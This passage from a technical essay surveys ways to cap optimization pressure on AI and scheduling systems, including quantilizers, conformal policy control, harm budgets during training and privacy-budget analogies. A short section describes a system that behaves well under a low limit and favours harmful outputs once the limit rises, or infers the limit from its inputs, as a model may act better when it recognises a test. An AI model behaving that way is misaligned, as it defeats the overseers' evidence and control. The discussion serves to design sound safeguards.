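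For rare catastrophes, this method has the same weakness as pricing. On a scale from 0 to 1, a one-in-a-billion blackout adds at most a billionth to the average error, so it hardly affects q. With k at 0.00005, an operator following the method would use the full 6.64 bits and accept a 10% worst-case chance of a blackout. The operator could stretch the scale so that a blackout counts for far more than a poor schedule, but would then need to know the average error much more precisely. Theoretical limits can also be very loose. Gillen cites one of about 16% for an image classifier whose estimated error is 1.8%. In the example above, the operator would lose about 1.6 bits to an overestimate that large.

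One commenter on Gillen's post noted that nearly every way of restraining an optimizer is the best solution to some worst-case problem, so the choice depends on which problem resembles reality. Gillen agreed, and replied that his version avoids guessing a number. Training a quantilizer is also an open problem, according to an author at Forethought, a research organisation. For small budgets, engineers can avoid training by drawing outputs and ranking them, but at 30 bits this would take over a billion draws.

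Another commenter worried that people would always be tempted to allow slightly more optimization, because each increase does little damage until one crosses a threshold. Gillen also agreed with this, though he hoped that a q derived from theory would be a little less tempting to change. The grid operator would face this temptation immediately, because one more bit could raise the share of good schedules from 10% to 20% while raising the worst-case chance of a blackout only from 1% to 2%.

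## Can the limit be calibrated directly from data?

The budgets so far all start from an estimate of p0. The method in *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) does not require one. The operator states a tolerated harm rate, α, and supplies records from a system whose risk is already acceptable. The method uses those records to calculate how far a more optimized system may depart from the first one.

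Engineers usually choose a KL penalty or a likelihood-ratio cap by trial and error, because neither number translates directly into a harm rate. Each trial means running a system that may be unsafe and counting the harm. Prinster and colleagues argue that these trials are unnecessary, because the designer knows exactly how much more likely the new system is to produce a given output than the old one, even without knowing how the world will respond to that output.

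### From a harm rate to a cap

A *policy* is a rule that gives every possible output a probability in each situation. The method needs two of them. The safe policy, π0, plays the part of the base distribution, and the optimized policy, πt, can come from any kind of training. For each output, the method takes the smaller of πt and β·π0, where β is the number it has to choose. The results no longer add up to one, so it divides them by their total, ψ:

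new probability = min(πt, β·π0) / ψ

A very small β gives back the safe policy, and a very large one gives the optimized policy.

Dividing by ψ makes the true likelihood-ratio cap β/ψ, which can be much larger than β. Suppose an optimized grid scheduler picks at random from the cheapest 1% of schedules 99% of the time and copies the safe policy otherwise. Each of the cheapest schedules is then about 99 times as likely as under the safe policy, and each of the others is a hundredth as likely. Clipping at β = 10 leaves the cheapest schedules with a total weight of 0.1 and the others with about 0.01, so ψ is 0.11 and the true cap is about 91. For a true cap of 10, β would have to be about 0.11, which makes ψ 0.011. An engineer who set β = 10 to get a cap of 10 would exceed the intended limit by more than three bits.

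To choose β, the method reweights the safe policy's records by importance sampling, so a recorded schedule that a candidate policy makes five times as likely counts five times. Let w_i be the weight of record i, and l_i its loss, which lies between 0 and a maximum of B. The next schedule isn't in the records, so the method adds an imaginary record with the largest possible weight, w_max, and the worst possible loss. A candidate β passes if the weighted average loss is within the tolerance:

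(w_1·l_1 + … + w_n·l_n + w_max·B) / (w_1 + … + w_n + w_max) ≤ α

The search runs from the smallest β upwards, stops at the first failure and keeps the last value that passed. If even the smallest β fails, the operator gets the safe policy.

The search has to run in this direction because the estimated harm can rise above α and then fall below it again as β grows. Testing every β and taking the boldest one that passes would tend to select a policy that, by chance, looks less harmful in the records than it is. If the search stops at the first failure, the guarantee accounts for how β was chosen.

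In later rounds, the records come from several earlier policies, and computing the exact weights requires a sum over every possible order of the records. This is infeasible for a large dataset, so the published algorithm treats the earlier policies as a single mixture. It also estimates w_max from a sample of outputs. The theorem, however, assumes exact weights. In the first round, every record comes from the safe policy and no weight can exceed β/ψ, so an operator can set w_max to that value instead of estimating it.

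The system can then sample from the new policy without retraining. It draws a schedule from the safe policy and accepts it with probability (πt/π0)/β, or always if that value is above one. If it rejects the schedule, it draws again. This takes β/ψ draws on average, so a true cap of 10 takes ten draws per schedule, the same as best-of-10. The system could also draw from the optimized policy and reject most of the schedules that are far more likely under that policy than under the safe one. This would take about 91 draws in the example, but it is faster than the first method when β is large.

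### The guarantee and its stability term

Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss of the next output is at most:

α + max(α, B − α)·ε

ε is the average relative change in β when one record replaces another, so it measures how sensitive the choice of β is to individual records. If α is 20%, B is 1 and replacing a record changes β by 5% on average, the guarantee is 24% instead of 20%.

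The second term is a much bigger problem for rare harms. The grid's tolerance of 1% over a million schedules gives an α of one in 100 million, so the second term is almost exactly ε. The harm rate stays within even twice the tolerance only if ε is no more than about one in 100 million. ε may be that small, because only a harmful record would change β much and such records are rare, but the theorem takes ε as given, so the operator would have to establish this separately.

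For a related method, the paper describes offsetting the extra term by targeting a stricter α, which allows for the worst possible next record. One more harmful record could halve the grid's cap, so a similar adjustment here would probably leave no room for selection.

### Experiments with common failures

In the first policy experiment, a learner chose which data points to label next to improve its predictions. Prinster and colleagues used three datasets, on a robot arm, aircraft wing noise and medical spending, and marked some data points as infeasible. Points with unusual combinations of features were more likely to be infeasible, and the learner tended to choose these points because its predictions for them were the most uncertain. The safe policy was the distribution that supplied the first 48 points, of which about ten served as calibration records. With α at 0.2, the method kept the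 rate of infeasible choices at the target over ten rounds while prediction error fell. In some cases, the error was lower than without any limit.

The second experiment simulated the design of biological molecules. A small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols, and a sequence was infeasible if it contained a forbidden pair of neighbours, much as a cell may be unable to produce certain proteins. Prinster and colleagues trained the safe policy on about 100,000 sequences scored during an earlier search, then optimized it for 20 rounds with a training method they chose because it was known to produce many infeasible sequences. The infeasible share quickly passed 80% without a limit, but followed the chosen α when they set one. Values of α above 0.6 gave slightly better sequences than no limit.

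They also compared the method with a standard optimizer that learns constraints as it goes, on a two-dimensional test problem with α at 0.4. The standard optimizer broke the constraint at a rate far above 0.4 at all three settings they tried, while the limited version stayed well below that rate with similar or better results.

Limits probably improved performance because an infeasible sequence scores nothing, so avoiding one saves an attempt. But a harmful schedule in the grid's specification gap may be the cheapest, so avoiding it would make the score worse. The "moderate" limits that helped in the sequence experiment also let more than 60% of proposals fail. These experiments are good evidence that the method can hold a common failure near a chosen rate, but they don't test it on rare failures.

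### A billion clean records

The condition for passing shows what happens with rare harms. If all n records are harmless and B is 1, only the imaginary record contributes any loss. The real records have an average weight of about 1, so their weights add up to about n, and w_max is the true cap, which we can call c. The condition becomes:

c / (n + c) ≤ α

When α is small, this means c can be at most about αn. When α is 0.2, ten clean records allow a cap of 2.5, which is why the learner could start with so few. On the grid, a cap of 10 needs a billion clean records, or 9,500 years of schedules. With fewer than about 100 million records, even the safe policy fails. The theorem also assumes that the safe policy's harm rate is at most α, and even that is very hard to show for the grid.

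The 3/n rule needs three billion clean tests for the same cap. Conformal Policy Control needs a third as many because its guarantee is weaker. It counts one imaginary harmful record among n, which amounts to a harm rate of 1/n, while the 3/n rule uses a 95% upper limit on the harm rate.

The guarantee holds on average over all the sets of records the operator might have collected. Suppose the grid's true p0 is three in a billion and the operator has a billion records. In the worst case, every harmful schedule is among those the optimized policy favours most, so k harmful records reduce the largest cap to 10/(k + 1).

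| Harmful records found | Chance | Largest cap | Harm rate after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 10 | 3 in 100 million |
| 1 | 15% | 5 | 1.5 in 100 million |
| 2 | 22% | 3.3 | 1 in 100 million |
| 3 or more | 58% | 2.5 or less | 0.75 in 100 million or less |

The average harm rate is 0.95 in 100 million, just within the tolerance. But the operator has a 20% chance of exceeding the tolerance, and the harm rate is highest when the fewest records are harmful. With no harmful records, the chance of a blackout over a million schedules would be about 3%, and the operator would see no sign of this risk in the data.

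For common harms, the method can allow much more optimization than the worst-case formula because the records show where the harmful outputs rank. Suppose 1% of safe schedules leave less voltage margin than the operator would like, and the operator would accept 2%. The worst-case formula allows a factor of two, or one bit. But if low-margin schedules are no more common among the cheapest schedules than elsewhere, their reweighted rate stays near 1%. A year of records, about 105,000 schedules, would usually let the optimized scheduler from the earlier example run unchanged, with a cap of about 99. If the low-margin schedules were the cheapest ones, the same records would stop the search at a cap of about two.

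The guarantee is also an average over situations. If all the harm fell in the 1% of schedules issued during storms, the harm rate in a storm could be 100 times α. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is less informative about individual decisions, and that it depends on the mix of situations staying the same. A scheduler that keeps a power line hot would itself change that mix. If the mix changes for outside reasons, the operator may have to recalibrate during deployment.

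The method also has to calculate how likely each policy is to produce a given output. A language model provides these probabilities token by token, but a scheduler that searches for the cheapest plan and then repairs it may have no formula for them. Prinster and colleagues suggest estimating the ratios between the policies' probabilities in such cases, although they note in their review of earlier work that estimation errors invalidate this kind of guarantee.

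### Approving or rejecting a new policy

An older approach tests one new policy and either approves it or keeps the old one. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), the user sets a minimum performance and a probability δ of approving a policy that falls below it. The algorithm uses a fifth of the recorded data to find a promising policy, then reweights the rest to calculate a lower bound on that policy's performance. If the bound is below the minimum, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found".

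Thomas and colleagues reserve most of the data for a single test because each extra policy tested on the same data adds another chance of error. With two candidates, the chance of approving a bad one can be as high as 2δ. Prinster and colleagues address the same selection problem by searching upwards from the smallest β.

The algorithm was tested with δ at 5% on a small grid world, a simulated car that has to climb a hill, and a model of online advertising built from a large company's data. On the car task, the strictest version found an improvement after 900 recorded runs, or 400 with cross-validation. A version that estimated uncertainty by resampling the data needed as few as 50 runs, but it can exceed the stated error rate. In these tests, the algorithm wrongly approved policies less than 0.6% of the time on the car task and never on the other two.

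When data were scarce, Thomas and colleagues also mixed the new policy with the old one to limit how far it could move. Mixing is a poor substitute for a likelihood-ratio cap, because even a 1% share of the new policy can make a rare disastrous schedule millions of times as likely.

The rarity problem is worse here. The strict version allows for harm absent from the records by adding a margin of 7c·ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)), where c is the largest value a reweighted record can take. With a cap of 10 and no recorded harm, the margin is about 86/n at 95% confidence.

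| Method | Clean records needed for a cap of 10 | Type of guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal Policy Control | 1 billion | Average, plus the stability term |
| 3/n rule | 3 billion | 95% confidence |
| Strict version of the 2015 method, applied to harm | 8.6 billion | 95% confidence |

The 2015 paper also wrongly bounded the chance of approving at least one bad policy over k rounds at 2δ. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected this bound to kδ, which reaches 100% after 20 rounds if δ is 5% per round. *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026), which builds on the method, halves the permitted error each round so that the total never exceeds δ.

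### Limiting measured harm during training

Engineers can limit the harm they measure while training a system, instead of limiting how far it moves from its base. Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, did this with a small model that answers questions about images. Under its two budgets, the model could help with at most 10% of harmful requests and refuse at most 10% of harmless ones.

A separate AI model scored each response for harm and refusal. Training subtracted a penalty from the reward, equal to the score times a multiplier λ. After every step, λ changed in proportion to the difference between the average score and the budget ε:

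λ ← λ + 0.5·(average score − ε)

The penalty therefore grows while the model is over budget and shrinks once it is under. The algorithm keeps λ between 0 and 10.

The scorer overstated refusals by 16 percentage points, so it would have reported a rate above 10% even if the model had never refused anything. The refusal penalty kept growing and pushed the model to answer requests it should have declined. Han proves that if the scorer is off by b and λ settles between its limits, the true rate settles at ε − b. To correct the scores, he fitted a conversion curve to about 200 labelled responses for each question.

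The second fault was in the training algorithm, which compares several responses to the same prompt. On a harmful prompt, a response with harm score p gets a reward of 1 − (1 + λ)·p. The standard algorithm then divides by the spread of rewards within the group, which is also proportional to 1 + λ. The factor cancels, so a larger penalty doesn't change what the model learns from harmful prompts. Han fixed this by rescaling the reward and the penalty separately before combining them.

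The table gives the averages of three training runs, tested on 1,037 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers and on an unfamiliar benchmark that hides the harmful request in an image.

| Training | Harmful responses | Harmful responses, unfamiliar benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| No budget | 8.9% | 28.9% |
| Budget with uncorrected scores | 7.6% | 23.6% |
| Budget with corrected scores | 4.8% | 12.8% |

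The corrected model refused at most 2% of 400 harmless requests. With a different scorer, tightening the harm budget from 20% to 10% to 5% reduced harmful responses from 12.0% to 7.6% to 6.5%. The model still had not met the 5% budget when training ended, and the 10% budget made almost no difference in one of three runs. A person who labelled 200 responses without seeing the automatic labels mostly agreed with the main judge. Adjusting the results to match that person's labels raised the three rates to 12.9%, 9.1% and 8.2% but kept them in the same order.

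This kind of harm budget is easier to interpret than a number of bits, and it lets the model change in harmless ways. But it only works for harm that the scorer can recognise and that occurs during training. Each of Han's runs produced about 2,600 responses, so a one-in-a-billion harm would almost certainly not have appeared. Even the corrected scores were off by about one percentage point, which is a million times the harm rate the grid operator tolerates. The operator could use a measured budget for low-margin schedules and still need a likelihood-ratio cap for blackouts, because the cap also limits harms that no scorer recognises.

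## Should the budget change as deployment evidence comes in?

Most of the methods so far set a limit using evidence the operator has before deployment. Once the scheduler is running, every harmless schedule is further evidence that the operator could use to allow more selection.

### Loosening one bit at a time

By the 3/n rule, M harmless schedules at b bits show with 95% confidence that the harm rate at that setting is at most about 3/M. For a quantilizer, one more bit keeps the better half of the outputs it was already choosing from. Each of these becomes twice as likely, so the harm rate can at most double, to 6/M. The operator can allow the extra bit once 6/M is no higher than the harm tolerated per decision, T/N:

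M ≥ 6N/T

The same rule holds for best-of-n if the extra bit doubles n. Best-of-n picks a given output with probability A^n − B^n, and A^(2n) − B^(2n) equals (A^n − B^n)·(A^n + B^n). The second factor is never more than 2, so doubling n at most doubles the probability of picking that output.

Each one-bit increase in the budget halves the weight of earlier evidence. If the harm rate is p at the new setting, it was at least p/2 at the old one, so a harmless schedule from before the increase counts as half a schedule. The first bit requires 6N/T harmless schedules, and each further bit requires another 3N/T.

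| Harm tolerated per schedule | Time to the first extra bit | Time to each further bit |
|---|---|---|
| One in 100 | 2 days | 1 day |
| One in 10,000 | 7 months | 3.5 months |
| One in a million | 57 years | 29 years |
| One in 100 million (the grid's blackout limit) | 5,700 years | 2,850 years |

The grid's deployment lasts nine and a half years. Even if the operator allowed a fresh 1% risk for the remaining time, this rule would permit the extra bit only for the last six days. The rule is practical for frequent, minor harms, such as schedules that leave too little voltage margin.

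These times also depend on the assumption that schedules are independent tests. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* finds that when tests may not be independent, a long enough run of harmless ones can lower an assessor's confidence. One explanation is that such a run is also consistent with failures that come in clusters, and the next cluster may not have started yet.

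### What a clean record can rule out

Deployment evidence reveals large errors in p0 more readily than small ones. Strigini (2025) gives an example in which 90% of newly certified airliner models crash at most once in 10 million flights, but 10% crash once in 100 flights. A passenger on a new model faces a crash risk of about one in 1,000, nearly all of it from the bad 10%. After 1,000 flights without an accident, the risk would be about 1.5 in 10 million, because a bad model would almost certainly have crashed by then. But if the bad models crashed once in 100,000 flights, the same 1,000 flights would hardly change the risk.

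A million harmless schedules would practically rule out a harm rate of one in 100,000. But a rate of one in 10 million, ten times what the operator tolerates, would remain almost as plausible as before.

To justify more than this, the operator needs confidence from another source. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) uses the conservative Bayesian method to calculate how far a clean record extends such confidence. Its main example is a growing fleet of autonomous vehicles. The assessor states a probability that the system has no dangerous fault, and the calculation uses the worst possible harm rate for the case where it has one. The result is a *confidence horizon*, the amount of further operation for which the chance of an accident stays within a chosen limit.

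If the limit is 1% and the assessor starts out about 98% sure that there is no fault, the horizon is five times as long as the clean operation so far. If the assessor starts out 96% sure, the horizon is only as long as that operation.

This applies well to a quantilizer. If none of the top eighth of schedules can cause a blackout, none of the top sixteenth can either. If some can, going from 3 bits to 4 at most doubles the blackout rate. One year without a blackout at 3 bits would therefore support five more years at 3 bits, or two and a half years at 4 bits.

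The horizon shrinks whenever exposure grows, so gradual changes are safer. In one example from Bishop and colleagues, five vehicles run for two years without an accident. That record would support another ten years at the same fleet size, but adding ten vehicles a month cuts the horizon to ten months. If only three vehicles a month are added during the first year, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months.

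A 1% limit for each horizon doesn't limit the risk over the whole deployment to 1%. An assessor who starts with a 2% doubt that the base distribution is free of harmful schedules could be accepting up to a 2% chance of a blackout in total. Being 98% confident of this is also hard to defend. Bishop and colleagues allow a very low harm rate instead of zero, but the horizon must then be short enough for that rate to add little risk.

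### Looking at the data repeatedly

*Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) explains that an ordinary confidence limit is valid only at a sample size chosen in advance. In *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023) simulated a trial of a treatment with no effect. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant with 142 patients in each group, became significant with 143, and was no longer significant by the end of the trial. Researchers who checked after every patient could have stopped early and wrongly concluded that the treatment worked.

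The 3/M limit doesn't have this problem during the first clean run. If the true harm rate is p, the limit falls below p only after 3/p harmless schedules in a row. The chance of a run that long is 5%, however often the operator looks. Loosening in steps is safe for a similar reason, provided the operator never loosens again after a harm. The system has to enter the lowest setting that is too dangerous before it can reach any higher one, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

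An operator who resets the count after a harm and tries again may loosen the limit because of luck. If the true harm rate is 3/M, each attempt to complete M harmless schedules has a 5% chance of success, so 14 attempts have about an even chance of producing at least one success. An operator who kept trying would eventually loosen the limit on any system that sometimes avoids harm.

Clinical researchers solve this with *alpha-spending*. Alpha is the permitted chance of a false positive, usually 5%. *Statistical considerations for stopping systemic lupus erythematosus clinical trials earlier* compares it to $5 in a bank account, to be divided among several tests. Four evenly spaced tests at 5% each give an overall false-positive chance of about 13%. The article's figure of about 20% is the sum of the four, which is too high because later tests reuse earlier data.

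Researchers can choose how much of a trial's false-positive budget to use at each test. With five evenly spaced tests, the Pocock method requires a p-value below about 0.016 at every test. The O'Brien–Fleming method starts with a very strict threshold and relaxes it to about 0.04 by the last test. Ciolino and colleagues describe a Brazilian stroke trial that planned to test after a quarter, half and three-quarters of its 690 patients. The threshold for the first test was 0.0125, and the trial stopped after that test gave a p-value of 0.004.

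A grid operator could allow a 2.5% chance of error in the limit set after the first clean run, 1.25% after the second, and half the previous percentage after each later one. The limits for the first three runs would be 3.7/M, 4.4/M and 5.1/M. The chance that any limit is ever wrong would stay below 5%, however many attempts the operator made.

*Confidence sequences* handle continuous monitoring more generally. In *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) construct a range for every sample size, with a 95% probability that all the ranges contain the true value at once. The operator can then stop or act at any time, for any reason. These ranges can stay less than twice as wide as ordinary ones, but because width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, matching ordinary precision could take up to four times as much data.

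Confidence sequences apply directly to anything the operator can measure on every schedule, such as voltage margin. Howard and colleagues' method doesn't require a constant average, so it still works while the limit changes. But it then bounds the average over all schedules so far, so the operator still needs the doubling argument to predict the next setting. Conformal Policy Control, which Prinster and colleagues designed for repeated rounds, also recalibrates as data arrive.

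These tools work only if the operator sets the rule before seeing the data. FDA's draft guidance *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) requires researchers to specify possible changes before a trial starts. It warns that changing the sample size in response to results can more than double the rate of false positives if the analysis ignores the change.

### Changing the bits within a fixed allowance

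The operator can also vary the number of bits without learning anything new about harm. Privacy researchers have studied a closely related problem in *differential privacy*, where a parameter ε limits how much one person's record can change the logarithm of the probability of any answer to a query. An analyst often chooses the next query, and how much ε to use on it, after seeing earlier answers.

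*Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) defines two tools for tracking privacy loss during an analysis. A *privacy filter* takes a total budget and halts the analysis before the privacy loss exceeds it. A *privacy odometer* has no preset budget and reports an upper limit on the loss so far. The paper proves that adding up the ε values, which limit the privacy loss at each step, gives a valid filter and a valid odometer, even if the analyst chooses each value in response to earlier answers.

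For 10,000 queries with an ε of 0.01 each, simple addition gives a total loss of 100. The "advanced composition" theorem gives a tighter total of about 6, if the analyst accepts a one-in-a-million chance that the loss is higher. But Rogers and colleagues show that this formula can fail when the analyst chooses the ε values along the way. They construct a filter that does almost as well, and prove that an odometer sometimes has to do slightly worse. *DDUO* (2021) notes that Feldman and Zrnic later built filters and odometers for a version of differential privacy based on Rényi divergence.

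Simple addition carries over to harm exactly. The grid's 1% tolerance can be divided into ten million units of one in a billion. A schedule at b bits uses 2^b units, so an unselected schedule uses one and a schedule at 3.32 bits uses ten. The operator may choose b for each schedule based on everything that has happened so far, but must reserve one unit for every schedule still to come. The chance of a blackout then stays within 1%, as long as p0 is a valid limit whatever came before. If the first half of the deployment used no selection, 9.5 million units would remain for the other 500,000 schedules, which is 19 units, or 4.25 bits, per schedule.

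Advanced composition fits less well, because its chance of failure would have to count toward the 1% tolerance. An odometer is little use for blackouts, because it can show that the system has exceeded a safe total only after the operator has taken the risk. No filter allows the total to increase on the grounds that an outcome was harmless.

### When the harm itself comes too late

The loosening rule relies on the absence of harm as evidence, and evidence from a blackout would come too late to prevent it. The operator therefore needs to watch for a more frequent event, such as a near miss in which the voltage comes close to the level at which generators disconnect.

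Suppose one near miss in 1,000 turns into a blackout. The operator can then tolerate a near miss in one schedule out of 100,000, and the first extra bit would require 600,000 schedules without a near miss, which would take 5.7 years instead of 5,700. But the shorter time depends entirely on the one-in-1,000 figure and, as with the human schedulers' records, counting near misses can't establish that figure in any practical time.

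The operator has to support that figure another way, for example by replaying near misses in a detailed simulation with slightly worse conditions. *CUBICS* (2026) treats near misses as one kind of evidence alongside tests and field data. Bishop and colleagues say the major concern at this stage is how such early indicators relate to actual accidents.

Selection can also break the link between near misses and blackouts. If the score penalises low voltage margin, the system will avoid schedules that cause voltage near misses, but it may choose more schedules that cause blackouts in other ways. Near misses would then become less frequent even as the danger rose. An operator who wants to use near misses as a warning should therefore keep them out of the score.

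For a language model, the elicitation probability that Jones and colleagues measure could serve as an early indicator, because it can rise before any harmful response appears. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. They note that beta-test data can make the test queries more realistic but can't account for changes over time.

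### Tightening quickly and loosening slowly

Software companies already change which releases they allow in response to small failures. An *error budget* is the amount of failure that a reliability target permits, so a target of 99.9% permits about 40 minutes of failure in four weeks. Under Google's *Example Error Budget Policy*, a team that has exceeded its budget over the past four weeks halts nearly all changes and releases. Releases can resume once enough old failures drop out of that window.

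This works because the failures are frequent and the service recovers from them. The grid's blackout allowance is one-hundredth of a blackout, so a single blackout uses a hundred times the allowance, and until then the operator has used none of it. An error budget for low-margin schedules would make more sense, with a rule that the system loses one bit of its optimization budget when the error budget runs out. Google Cloud (2018) reports that when developers keep working during a freeze, unreleased changes can pile up and cause a series of broken releases afterwards. To avoid a similar problem, a grid operator who ends a freeze should restore the bits one at a time.

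Factories have long used asymmetric rules for inspecting batches of goods. According to SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*, a single rejected batch ends reduced inspection, but a supplier has to build up a score of at least 30 to qualify for it. ISO (1999) explains that tightening inspection protects the consumer, while loosening it is an incentive the responsible authority may choose to offer. Medical trials can also have asymmetric stopping rules. The protocol for *Aspirin to target arterial events in chronic kidney disease (ATTACK)* states that stopping for harm should require less evidence than stopping for benefit.

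To apply the same reasoning to the grid, suppose, as before, that each bit saves €100 per schedule and a blackout costs €10 billion. Removing one bit for a month costs €864,000 and halves the worst-case harm. This prevents €4.3 million of expected damage if a warning is real and the harm rate is ten times the tolerated level, and €430,000 if the warning is false. Tightening is therefore worthwhile if the warning has more than a one-in-nine chance of being real.

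But a very asymmetric rule can reduce the budget to zero. If the system lost a bit at every false alarm, had one false alarm a year and needed three clean years to regain a bit, a budget of 3.32 bits would be gone after four years. The operator can avoid this by restoring the bit as soon as an investigation shows that the alarm was false, because the earlier evidence still holds.

Never raising the budget is simpler, and for blackouts it gives up almost nothing, since the evidence to justify an increase won't arrive during the deployment. It also removes the temptation to treat a few quiet years as proof of safety. But the budget should still be able to fall, because one bad year can show that p0 was far too low. The best policy for the grid is probably a blackout cap that can only fall, with a separate limit for minor harms that can rise or fall.

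### A system that behaves well until the limit rises

The doubling argument depends on how the system selects. Under a likelihood-ratio cap, a system could choose harmless schedules when the cap is 3 bits and favour harmful ones when it is 4. Its clean record at 3 bits would not show how it behaves at 4, so the only limit on the harm rate would be the original bound of 16 times p0.

A quantilizer can't hold harmful outputs back in this way, because at 3 bits half of its choices already come from the top sixteenth. For other systems, the operator can get the same protection with a second cap. At each step, no output may become more than twice as likely as it currently is in the same situation.

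Both protections fail if the base model or the score changes when the limit does. A model that can detect the current limit could behave differently under different limits, just as a model can behave better when it recognises a test. Engineers can keep the limit out of the model's inputs and run the selection in separate code. This may not be enough, because the model could still infer the limit from recent schedules, which get cheaper as selection increases.

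### What should reset the evidence

After any change, the operator has to decide how much of the old record still counts. The argument for an extra bit applies to other changes too. If a change makes no combination of situation and output more than c times as likely, then M harmless schedules from before the change count as M/c. For an extra bit, c is 2. If the new system can do something the old one never did, no finite c works, and the count restarts at zero.

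**A new specification** that only adds rules doesn't always require collecting evidence from scratch. If a new rule removes 10% of schedules, as in the earlier example, and the system chooses among the rest in the same proportions as before, nine-tenths of the record still applies. Removing a rule, however, admits schedules that the record doesn't cover.

A new model should usually reset the deployment record, because two language models may behave almost identically on average and still differ by a factor of a million in the probability they assign to a rare output. The operator can keep part of the record only by enforcing a cap on how far the new model diverges from the old one.

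**A new use** is harder to judge because nobody knows the exact probability of each situation. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, criticise the common practice of keeping either all the old evidence or none of it. They consider an autonomous vehicle that has driven safely in winter and will now drive in summer, when the share of adverse situations falls from 14% to 9%. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. In their conservative calculation, 1,000 winter runs without a failure can replace only about 120 summer runs.

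If only the balance between adverse and ordinary situations had changed, c would be 0.91/0.86, or 1.06, and the 1,000 winter runs would count as about 945. The much lower figure allows for the possibility that the dangers within each group also differ in summer. It also depends on the 90% confidence, which the shares of 14% and 9% support but don't determine. Beyond a certain point, more winter driving adds almost nothing, because it can't show whether summer is worse. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues assume that the vehicle's software stays the same and leave updates to future work. A grid operator who replaced the scheduler's model and connected a new undersea cable in the same month would have little basis for keeping any of the old record.

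## What can the setting of privacy budgets teach?

A privacy filter can enforce an allowance, but someone has to choose how large the allowance should be. Statistical agencies and technology companies have made this choice for years, and the limit they set is mathematically almost the same as a likelihood-ratio cap.

### What ε limits

An agency that uses differential privacy adds random noise to its results before publishing them. The system is differentially private if, for any two databases that are identical except for one person's record, every possible result is at most e^ε times as likely with one as with the other. Hsu, Gaboardi and colleagues (2014), in *Differential Privacy*, use this to limit how much taking part can raise the chance of a bad event. Suppose someone worries that joining a medical study will raise their insurance premiums. If joining can affect the insurer only through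 the published result, it multiplies the chance of a rise by at most e^ε.

A smaller ε requires more noise. In a survey of N people, one person's answer can change the share of smokers by at most 1/N. The standard method adds noise with an average size of 1/(N·ε), which is one percentage point for 1,000 people and an ε of 0.1.

The same limit applies to what an attacker can learn. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that a certain person has diabetes, and the agency would tolerate a rise to 5%. The odds would go from 1 to 99 to 1 to 19, and a published result can multiply them by at most e^ε:

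e^ε ≤ (1/19) / (1/99) = 5.21, so ε ≤ ln(5.21) ≈ 1.65

The grid's budget has the same form, with p0 replacing the attacker's starting estimate and T/N replacing the tolerated estimate. Their ratio is ten, so the budget is ln(10), or 2.30 in natural-log units, which equals 3.32 bits. Odds and probabilities are nearly equal for events this rare.

The limit covers only what the attacker learns from that person's own record. A study might show that smoking causes cancer, which changes the estimated cancer risk of every smoker, including those who never took part. *Differential Privacy in Practice* (Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan, 2019) explains that the definition doesn't count this as a breach.

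When an agency publishes several results, each with its own noise, the factors multiply and the ε values add. Under this rule, called basic composition, k results with the same ε have a total of at most kε. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, an agency with a budget of 2 could answer two queries at an ε of 1, or one at 1 and two at ½, and would then have to retire the dataset. However the agency divided that budget, an attacker who started at 1% could reach at most 6.9%.

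A privacy budget therefore resembles the grid's limit on a whole deployment more than its limit on each schedule, because an attacker can combine all the published results. What the budget applies to matters as much as its size. Dwork and colleagues point out that a film service could apply the same ε to each film a person watches or to the person's whole viewing history, but only the second would hide a taste for pornography.

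### Ways of choosing ε

In *How Much Is Enough?*, Lee and Clifton (2011) start from a tolerated risk of disclosure. They imagine a school with four students, one of whom has been on academic probation. The school publishes the average number of absences among the other three, plus noise. An attacker knows everyone's absences but not who is missing from the average, so each student starts with a 25% chance of being the one on probation. The school wants to keep that chance below a third.

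The odds calculation would give an ε of ln(1.5), or 0.41. Lee and Clifton multiply this by the most that removing one student can change the average, divided by the largest difference between the possible averages. The result is 0.38 for the students' average absences and 0.34 for their average school year. For their median absences it is 1.62, although a more exact calculation allows about 2.8. In one example with ε set to 2, the attacker's confidence in the right answer reached 62% for absences but 34% for school year. The same ε can therefore leave very different risks, depending on the data and the question.

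Hsu and colleagues assume that people will join a study if the payment covers the extra loss they expect from taking part. If someone's expected loss without joining is E, joining adds at most (e^ε − 1)·E to it.

Suppose a study of smoking has 1,000 participants, each with an expected loss of €100, and €20,000 to compensate them. The money allows an ε of up to ln(1.2), or 0.18. If the researchers want the noise to stay within three percentage points 95% of the time, they need an ε of at least 0.10, so they can choose any value from 0.10 to 0.18. If they want it within one point, they need at least 0.30, and the compensation would cost about €35,000. The grid operator faces the same conflict between a ceiling and a floor. Recruiting 10,000 people would hardly help, because the researchers could use a lower ε but would have more people to pay, and the total would still be about €30,000.

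The model also implies that a private study can cost less than an ordinary one with the same accuracy, because participants who face less risk should accept less money.

*Differential Privacy* (2015) sets the privacy budget ε from the accuracy requirement alone, expressed as a confidence interval and a confidence level, which gives a minimum ε but no maximum.

*An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (Abowd and Schmutte, 2018) treats setting ε as a problem for society as a whole. According to the summary in *A Statistical Overview on Data Privacy* (2020), accuracy and privacy loss are both public goods, and the best ε is the one a social planner would choose. Everyone uses the same published tables, and one ε covers everyone in them. The planner would raise ε until a little more accuracy, valued across all its users, was worth no more than the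 privacy lost. This resembles putting a price on blackouts and is difficult for the same reason, because somebody has to estimate both values.

### The 2020 census

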